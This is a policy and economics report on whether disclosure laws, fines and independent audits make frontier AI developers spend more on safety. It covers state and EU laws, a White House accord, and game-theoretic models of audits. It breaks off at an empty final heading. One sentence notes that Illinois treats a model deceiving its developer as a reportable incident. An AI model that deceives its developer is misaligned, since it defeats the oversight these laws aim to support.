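# Do reporting rules, regulation and audits make organisations pay for AI safety?

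## How reporting rules, legal duties and audits reach a safety budget

Responsible AI practice is the work an organisation does to find, prevent and repair harms from its AI systems, including work on safety, fairness, privacy and security. Its safety spending is the money, staff and computing time it gives to this work, plus the delay it accepts. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws meant to raise that spending, or at least to make the work visible. Most of the newest laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, although each law sets its own threshold for which companies it covers.

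The laws use three instruments. A reporting requirement obliges a developer to tell the public or a regulator about risks, tests, practices or incidents. A legal obligation exposes the developer to a sanction for something it does or fails to do. In an external audit, outsiders examine a system or organisation against stated criteria. One statute can contain all three, but they affect a manager's budget in different ways and fail at different points.

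### What safety spending buys, and who approves it

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, provides a usable list of safety work. Large developers must describe how they test models for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors, how they protect model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft, how they respond to incidents, and how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use.

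Each of those items costs something. Testing needs evaluators, who measure what a model can do, and red-teamers, who attack the model to find ways round its safeguards. Both use computing time that researchers would like for training. Security needs engineers, and it slows everyone else down. Documentation needs writers and lawyers. Repairs are harder to price in advance, because a fault may need a new filter or months of retraining. Delay can be the largest cost, and it may never appear in a safety budget. A company that holds a model back for a month loses a month of revenue from it and may see a competitor release first.

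In a large company, one person rarely makes all these decisions. A head of safety may control a team's salaries while a head of research allocates computing time, a product executive sets the release date, and the board or finance chief sets the overall budget. The Illinois legislators seem to have had this in mind, since the auditor must assess whether the developer has appointed senior people to run its controls and given them the authority to do so. Outside pressure that reaches only the legal department will probably produce documents rather than more resources for safety.

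### Why a firm left alone may spend too little

Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. California's frontier law, whose text appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same figures but excludes any fall in share value, the one loss that investors would have guarded against anyway.

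A security upgrade might cost $10 million and remove $30 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear only $6 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The upgrade would leave society as a whole $20 million better off but the developer $4 million worse off, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down.

The benefit of safety work is also hard to measure. Unlike a product team, which can point to sales, a safety team has to point to an accident that did not happen, and the tools for estimating how likely it was are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Product launches compete with safety work for the same people, because an engineer who can build a good test of a model's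 hacking ability can usually also make the model better at something customers pay for.

Even without outside pressure, a firm has reasons to spend on safety. It loses customers if its model leaks their data, and a model that ignores instructions sells badly. Staff who care about safety may also leave a company that neglects it. The firm is therefore likely to underspend a little on safety work that also improves the product and a lot on preventing rare disasters that would harm outsiders. A rule could raise total spending without reducing that second shortfall if the extra money goes to work the company already had reason to do.

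### Reporting exposes a firm to people who can act

A reporting requirement can make a developer publish facts it might have preferred to keep private, such as that it skipped a planned test or that a safeguard failed half the time. Customers can then choose another supplier, investors can sell, journalists can write about the failure, and lawyers can quote the document in court. Managers who foresee this have a reason to pay for the test or fix the safeguard before publication. Reporting also requires somebody inside the company to find out the facts first. Illinois adds to that by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

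Reporting rules are most likely to fail when someone has to use what was published. Publication changes nothing unless a reader understands the document, cares about its contents and can respond. A hospital choosing among three AI suppliers, for example, learns little from their safety documents if all three look similar.

Some incident reports go only to officials. The bill passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and it exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. The public gets only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report starting in January 2029. Customers and investors can't identify and react to a particular incident from this, so any pressure has to come from officials.

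The definition of a reportable incident can also exclude events from reporting altogether. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Illinois similarly counts theft of a model's weights only if death or bodily injury follows, although it counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk even if no one is injured. Near misses, which are among the most useful things to report in aviation, will often fall outside these definitions.

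Finally, a developer can reduce its exposure by promising fewer tests, describing them vaguely or redacting passages. Illinois permits redactions for trade secrets and security but requires the developer to describe and justify them where it can.

Some supporters of these laws have a different purpose in mind. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies verifying it. By that standard, a reporting law could succeed without changing any company's budget, provided that legislators use what they learn.

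### A legal duty attaches a sanction

Regulation gives managers an expected penalty to weigh against the cost of compliance. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator finds and punishes a violation, multiplied by the cost of the punishment. A legal duty raises spending only if the law covers the company, officials can detect and prove a violation, the punishment is large enough to matter, and managers believe all of this when they set the budget.

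What counts as a violation matters as much as the size of the fine. California's penalty section, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. This framework is a published document saying which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The section does not list releasing a dangerous model as a violation in itself.

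The framework clause affects safety work most directly because it makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. It also gives careful lawyers a reason to keep those promises modest, since a pledge to complete a full security review before every release is much easier to break than a pledge to "consider appropriate measures." Illinois makes it slightly harder to weaken a framework by requiring developers that materially change theirs to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

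Symbolic compliance means meeting the form of a rule through documents, titles or committees without changing what the rule was meant to change. For example, a company can appoint a chief safety officer with no power over release dates, or write a framework that describes what it already does. Both cost money, and a regulator who checks only that the officer and the document exist will find full compliance.

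Coverage also has gaps. Illinois requires a basic transparency report and incident reports from every frontier developer, but the main penalty section covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for them, a $1 million fine is small, at less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

### An audit finds faults and leaves a record

An audit can reveal faults that managers did not know about and make them harder to ignore later. For example, a manager may not know that a departing employee can still log in to the servers that store the model. Once a dated audit report describes the fault, a director, regulator or opposing lawyer can ask what the manager did about it. Managers who expect an audit may also fix problems before the auditor arrives.

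An audit leads to a safer system only if the auditor has a useful scope, enough access, the skill to spot the fault and the independence to report it. The report then has to reach somebody with authority and money, and that person has to pay for the repair. Ideally, somebody checks the repair afterwards.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the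 redacted copy to the state.

The auditor examines only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes keeping to its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework. The auditor must describe material deviations and may recommend improvements, but the statute does not explicitly require the developer to adopt them.

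Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bills, names a voluntary 2023 framework from the US standards institute NIST as the only generally recognised one for AI risk management. The coalition likens AI auditors to accounting firms, whose reputations depend on honest work, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example is less reassuring than the coalition intends, because Andersen approved those accounts despite having a great deal to lose.

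### Ten findings and three repairs

Suppose a developer pays $2 million for an outside audit, and the auditor reports ten faults. The developer fixes three, formally accepts the risk of four, and postpones the other three until next year. Has the audit made the developer pay for safety?

The audit apparently increased safety spending by $2 million for the auditor, plus staff time and the three repairs. But the chief financial officer may have taken the $2 million out of the red-teaming budget, in which case total spending has hardly changed. Economists call it crowding out when one party's required spending leads another party, or another part of the same budget, to spend less. The company may also have planned the repairs before the auditor came.

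Activities are easy to count here. One audit produced ten findings, three of which were repaired, and that 30 percent repair rate looks poor.

The effect on safety depends on which three faults the company fixed. Suppose seven of the faults were missing records and three were gaps through which an outsider could steal the model's weights. Filling in three missing records is cheap and quick, but it leaves theft as likely as before. If the company instead closed the three gaps, it removed most of the danger, and the 30 percent figure badly understates what the audit achieved. If next year's audit finds only four faults, the company may be safer, or the auditor may have been less thorough. Harm is even harder to observe, because thefts of model weights are rare and a company can go years without one however little it spends on safety.

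Under the Illinois law, whether the state could act would also depend on the kind of fault. The Attorney General can seek a fine if one of the seven unrepaired findings shows that the company broke a commitment in its own framework. The company is free to ignore a finding that the framework should have contained a stronger commitment.

### The rules now bearing on AI developers

The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the penalties as later amendments left them. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

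| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, summarise training data; for the most capable, also test, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
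| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight, assess conformity | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
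| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Similar to SB 53, plus state registration and an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
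| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Meet the state's criteria and report yearly | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No fine; loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law | Register, stay independent, give the client a full report | 1 January 2029 | No fine set; removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

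The European fines are by far the largest for a big company, because they rise with its turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission impose them on providers of general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that had set aside money to bring hiring or credit systems into compliance by the original date of August 2026 got sixteen more months, and could spend that money on something else in the meantime.

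The three frontier AI laws in the United States share a core template, including definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The template became milder as it moved through the legislatures. California's drafters cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they then cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul's stated objection was that the bill lacked specificity, and the New York Law Journal (2025) also reports that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute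 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act left out the external audits contained in earlier drafts.

Illinois reintroduced an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to this annual audit in California or New York. California's two laws of September 2026 regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, private bodies meant to assess AI systems or developers under rules set or recognised by a government. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an organisation to develop or deploy AI, although Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the two laws as new audit requirements. SB 813 does give developers a mild incentive to be audited, because if someone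 sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

AB 1405 focuses on auditor independence. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to examine their own work or to seek a job with the client during the audit. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards. The law bans unregistered people from selling covered audits, but the sanction it specifies is removal from the registry, which would do little to deter someone who never registered.

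Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for verification bodies are due and a year before the auditor registry opens. Auditors doing the first mandatory audits may therefore have to decide for themselves what a competent audit involves.

Federal law could still displace the state rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois and California both passed their audit laws after the order. Illinois's law lets a developer comply through a designated federal law or guidance document instead, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and require independent audits.

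### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed a two-page accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that developers should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

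On paper, that last layer goes further than Illinois does, because it makes a named group of directors responsible for repairs. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is weaker. The companies "will aim" to hold it by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline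 for external auditor*.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) states that missing any of these deadlines carries no penalty, and Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the commitment by signing a contract on 30 December and announcing it, before anyone has examined a model. Still, these companies may care more about avoiding embarrassment in front of a president who controls federal contracts and export rules than about avoiding a $1 million fine, and the accord calls for auditors a year earlier than Illinois does. The accord probably does not count as an equivalent federal regime under the Illinois law, because a federal document must require audits to qualify.

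### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show when a fine or a disclosure duty should change spending, given assumptions about what managers want, but not how large the effect is in real companies. Randomised experiments can establish cause, but usually for smaller decisions than a frontier developer's budget. Natural experiments get closer to real behaviour by using a law's date, border or threshold to compare similar organisations that the law did and did not affect. The best ones come from other industries, and the American frontier laws will be hard to study this way because the same few companies fall under all of them. Interviews can reveal who won an argument over money and how, though people tend to recall their own part too favourably. Spending surveys rely on each company's own definition of safety spending and don't show what the money bought. Case reports of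 audits can trace a fault from discovery to repair, but only at companies that allowed publication.

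## What economic models predict about safety spending

Economic models of safety usually begin with a single firm that wants to keep its total bill as low as possible. The bill consists of what the firm spends on safety and what it expects to lose anyway. If the firm spends z, the remaining chance of a loss is p(z), and the loss would cost L, then the bill is

z + p(z) × L

Spending more on safety adds to the firm's costs but lowers its expected loss. The firm should keep spending while another euro reduces expected loss by more than one euro, and stop when the last euro reduces it by exactly one, which is where −p′(z) × L = 1. There is a stopping point because a sensible firm buys the most effective measures first, so each further euro achieves less.

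*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies this rule to a hypothetical maker of household appliances. A break-in to one of its databases would cost $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. The article assumes that spending z million dollars divides the chance by 1 + z. The first million halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. A fifth would save only $0.7 million, so the company stops at $4 million, which leaves a 4 percent chance of a break-in.

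A database of the same value with an 80 percent chance of a break-in gets less money, because the article assumes that early spending works far better on badly protected data. By its formula, spending $3 million cuts the expected loss from $80 million to about $1 million, and spending another million isn't worthwhile. A small safety budget can therefore mean that the company found a cheap remedy.

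### The 37 percent ceiling and its exceptions

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied how large the best security budget could be relative to the expected loss it guards against. They used two families of curves to describe how spending lowers the chance of a breach. For both, the best budget never exceeded about 37 percent (1/e) of the expected loss.

The number is easiest to derive when every euro removes the same share of the remaining risk, as in one of their two families. Let x be the expected loss that the first euro removes. The stopping rule sets the budget at ln(x)/x times the total expected loss. If x is below 1, the first euro doesn't pay for itself and the firm spends nothing. If x is 100, the measures work so well that the firm needs to spend only 4.6 percent of the expected loss. The share peaks at 1/e, when x = e.

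The ceiling doesn't hold for every reasonable curve, a question Gordon and Loeb had left open. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples by changing the curve's shape, for instance so that early spending achieves little. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* then kept the original conditions and still found cases where the best budget comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the figure could approach 100 percent.

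Willemson's cases involve threats that a firm can remove almost completely for a fixed sum. Suppose that spending €29 million would eliminate a €30 million expected loss, and that spending half as much would eliminate half of it. Every euro then saves slightly more than a euro, so the firm spends the full €29 million. Baryshnikov and Lelarge later showed that the ceiling holds if each further euro removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the euro before it, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Better filters on a chatbot may well meet that condition. Protecting model weights may not, because blocking nine of ten ways to steal them could achieve little until the company blocks the tenth.

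### What a fine is worth to a finance chief

The same arithmetic applies to a fine if the chance of a sanction replaces the chance of a break-in. The table compares a fine tied to turnover, as in the EU, with one capped at $1 million, as in California. It assumes a 5 percent chance of a sanction and a turnover of €20 billion.

| | Fine tied to turnover | Capped fine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sanction without extra spending | 5% | 5% |
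| Fine | 3% of €20 billion = €600 million | $1 million |
| Expected penalty | €30 million | $50,000 |
| Most the firm would spend to avoid it, at 37% | about €11 million | about $18,000 |

The capped fine is less than one engineer's annual pay. Even the European figure of €11 million is a maximum, which the firm spends only if halving the chance of a sanction costs about €7.6 million. If halving it costs €1 million, the firm spends about €4.4 million in all, and if halving it costs more than €21 million, the firm spends nothing.

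This spending lowers the company's chance of punishment, which may not be the same as lowering the chance of harm. If €2 million of legal drafting protects the company from a regulator as well as €11 million of testing does, a cost-minimising company will choose the drafting. In this model, symbolic compliance is the rational choice whenever the regulator can check documents more easily than systems.

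Fines are rarely the whole cost of a violation, though. Suppose a developer would lose customers worth $500 million in profit if they learned that it had broken its own safety framework, and a disclosure law raises the chance of their learning this from 2 to 5 percent. The law adds $15 million to the developer's expected loss. Suppose the published framework also gives opposing lawyers better evidence, which raises the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit from 1 to 1.5 percent. That adds $5 million. With the $50,000 expected fine, the total is just over $20 million, of which the fine is about 0.25 percent. The 37 percent ceiling rises to about $7.4 million.

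On these assumptions, a law with trivial fines could still meaningfully increase safety spending, but nearly all of its effect would depend on customers and courts. If customers never read the documents, the $15 million drops out of the calculation. The company already faced a 2 percent risk before the law, so only the increase above that counts.

A firm does not pay for harm to outsiders unless a law makes it. Gordon and Loeb's later work with colleagues, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarises, counts the loss to everyone instead of only the firm's own. In the earlier example of a security upgrade, the developer would bear $6 million of a $30 million expected harm, so the spending ceiling is $11 million for society but $2.2 million for the developer. An expected penalty of $24 million would close the gap by raising the developer's expected loss to $30 million.

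No penalty can make a company pay for all the harm from the largest accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $500 million, but its shareholders' expected loss is only $50 million. Liability after the event is therefore the weakest incentive to prevent the catastrophes that the American frontier laws define.

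### Two rivals

So far the firm has had no competitors. Now suppose that two developers each choose between a safe release and a quicker, unsafe one. Each cell gives firm A's profit, then firm B's.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A is unsafe** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If firm B releases a safe model, firm A earns 8 by releasing an unsafe one and 6 by releasing a safe one. If B's model is unsafe, A earns 3 with an unsafe model and 1 with a safe one. A therefore earns 2 more with an unsafe model whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release unsafe models and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by releasing safe ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to release a safe model doesn't help, since each firm gains 2 by breaking it.

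An expected penalty above 2 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 3, an unsafe firm earns 5 against a safe rival, compared with 6 if it is safe, and nothing against an unsafe rival, compared with 1 if it is safe. Both firms therefore choose safety, and neither pays the penalty. If each unit stands for €10 million, the expected penalty has to exceed €20 million. The European-style fine in the earlier example is large enough at €30 million, but a $1 million fine is too small even if the regulator catches every violation.

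The result also depends on the rule covering both firms. If the penalty applies only to A, then A behaves safely and earns 1, which is less than it earned with no law, while B cuts corners and earns 8. A company in A's position has good commercial reasons to oppose a rule that binds it alone and to support one that also binds its rivals. It would accept up to 3 units of compliance costs to get the broader rule.

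### Asking to be regulated

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such a rule several times in 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to a wise but slow-moving tree, and said that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A September essay warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". In November he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

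Axios reported in December that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

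In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic with quite different politics, shares part of the suspicion. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and wants regulation to change companies' incentives, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down.

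The two-firm game cannot reveal Amodei's motives, because a sincere company and a scheming one would make the same request. Suppose compliance costs every firm one unit. The two large firms each earn 5, which is still more than 3, but a start-up that would have earned 0.8 closes, and the large firms divide its customers. The rule makes the large firms' models safer and also protects those firms from competition.

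An exemption for small firms removes most of the cost to start-ups while keeping the penalty for the large companies that matter, and the revenue threshold in the state laws largely does this. A fixed computing threshold works less well, because more companies cross it each year as computing gets cheaper. Sacks is more convincing on this point, but his argument supports a different threshold, and the October post comes close to saying so.

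Sacks's alternative is product liability, which would make developers pay for harm to others after it happens, without requiring a regulator's approval. Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability relies on victims being able to prove what caused the harm and on the developer being able to pay.

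### One model provider and many customers

Most companies that use AI rent a model from a provider and adapt it, so safety work takes place in at least two firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally competes with the other agencies for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, through fines or a damaged reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

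a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful to an agency than data from its own customers. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, b sets how much accidents cost, and a is the cost that no amount of data removes. Tsoy notes that the formula is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

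Like a single firm, each agency adds data until the last item saves only as much as it costs. This gives the agency a target for total safety, k + n^ρ. If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 40, the agency adds data worth 60.

The provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge, so it can underinvest. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider €10 million and save five agencies €4 million each, or €20 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider 40 percent of the gain, it would collect only €8 million. It therefore turns the project down, even though the agencies together would have paid the €10 million. Nobody arranges this payment because each agency negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen its investment.

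Competition among the agencies, by contrast, raises safety spending. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Tsoy's main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers, so even this spending may be too little for the public.

Suppose a regulator audits the provider and requires it to raise its contribution from 40 to 70. Each agency still wants a total of 100, so it cuts its own contribution from 60 to 30. Total safety stays the same, which means the crowding out is complete. The rule raises the total only if it requires more than the total the agencies want. If it requires 120, for example, they add nothing and the total is 120. Tsoy presents it as reassuring that a minimum for the provider never lowers total safety, but under the formula a moderate minimum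 doesn't raise it either. The rule can still save money, because one provider does work that five agencies were each doing separately.

A minimum of 90 for the finished product changes nothing, because the agencies already reach 100. If the minimum is 130, the agencies have to make up whatever the provider doesn't supply, and in the model the provider doesn't cut back in response. The agencies may stop using AI if the minimum is too strict, just as too strict a minimum for the provider could drive it out of the market.

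Tsoy's analysis of liability is relevant to Sacks's proposal. If a law merely moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety spending stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by leaving every company with less profit to protect. Spending rises if safety work can prevent most of the added cost.

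Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, so the paper applies better to chatbots that insult customers or give bad advice than to the events covered by the Californian and Illinois laws. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that gets refunds right, but it has little reason to pay for a model that is harder to turn into a weapon.

### How a weak rule could lower safety

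*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety requirement can make the final product less safe. The paper considers a company that provides an AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution to safety, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

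In the model's simplest case, all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. If the provider and the specialist split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the current level. The provider can now contribute nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 alone and will still make a tiny profit by doing so. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The provider's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

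A drop of 0.01 is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, within their model, some weak minimum for the specialist backfires under every division of revenue that gives both companies a share. They also solved almost 50,000 versions of a game in which companies choose performance as well as safety. Again, the rules that backfired were those that set a minimum just below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the specialist.

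Setting minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. An agreement alone would not achieve this, because once the provider had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms openly call for it. Their explanation does not assume that these firms are trying to exclude competitors.

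Tsoy's model produces no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' earlier paper, which assumes quadratic costs and does not directly model downstream competition or bargaining. The point about bargaining is only partly right, because the companies in the earlier paper do bargain, but over shares of revenue and before anyone invests.

The models disagree mainly because their customers respond differently when a provider cuts back on safety. Tsoy's travel agency has a target of 100 and fills any gap below it, so a legal minimum of 90 gives the provider no new opportunity to leave safety work to the agency. Laufer and colleagues' specialist, left unregulated, adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives. Its provider has a reason to invest because cutting back would make the product less safe and reduce revenue. A legal minimum removes that reason by forcing the specialist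 to fill the gap. The models also differ in when payment is settled. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so customers will pay less if it neglects safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue shares are fixed before the provider invests.

Either pattern could occur in practice. A bank with its own testing team probably works to a target, while a small software company may run the same few checks on any model it rents. A weak duty on the specialist alone backfires, but that is not the present arrangement, because the frontier laws in the United States regulate the provider and the European Union's high-risk duties have not begun. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the provider helps somewhat, but less than regulating both.

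### Paying auditors to look hard

Most of these models assume that someone can measure safety. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones in advance. In their model, every AI company must have an auditor. A good auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, but its tools and staff cost one unit more than its clients will pay. A poor auditor catches none and breaks even. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave.

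The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which seems efficient because it pays only for results. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. The table shows an auditor's net income under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units, as in the paper's main simulations.

| How AI companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Pay unless it fails: good auditor | Pay unless it fails: poor auditor |
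|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row determines the outcome. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds no violations and never earns a bounty. It then stops investing in audit quality, the companies notice, and unsafe behaviour returns, which means the bounty can't sustain good audits. Under the other scheme, the good auditor earns 0.2 for keeping its clients' behaviour safe, while the poor one has to repay its fee. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of auditing well.

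Making auditors repay their fees when they miss something only partly solves the problem. When companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors become less careful until companies start cutting corners again. The government also needs to know enough to discover what an auditor missed, because otherwise no auditor ever repays a fee. Bova et al. add that failing to detect something could put an auditor out of business, which may discourage firms from entering the market.

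Better auditing can also do harm where the risk is low, because it slows useful products. In one illustration, Bova et al. suppose that skipping safety work makes developing a language model about four times as fast and carries a roughly 50 percent risk of disaster. They conclude that even then, auditing would mainly bring overregulation. That conclusion depends on treating the disaster as a loss to the developer alone. Once the model includes harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the technology's benefit to society, auditing does considerably better.

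None of the new American laws follows either payment scheme exactly. Illinois bans tying the fee to the result, which rules out bounties, but its law doesn't provide for taking the fee back. California's power to withdraw a verification organisation's designation comes closer, if the state finds out about a failed audit.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

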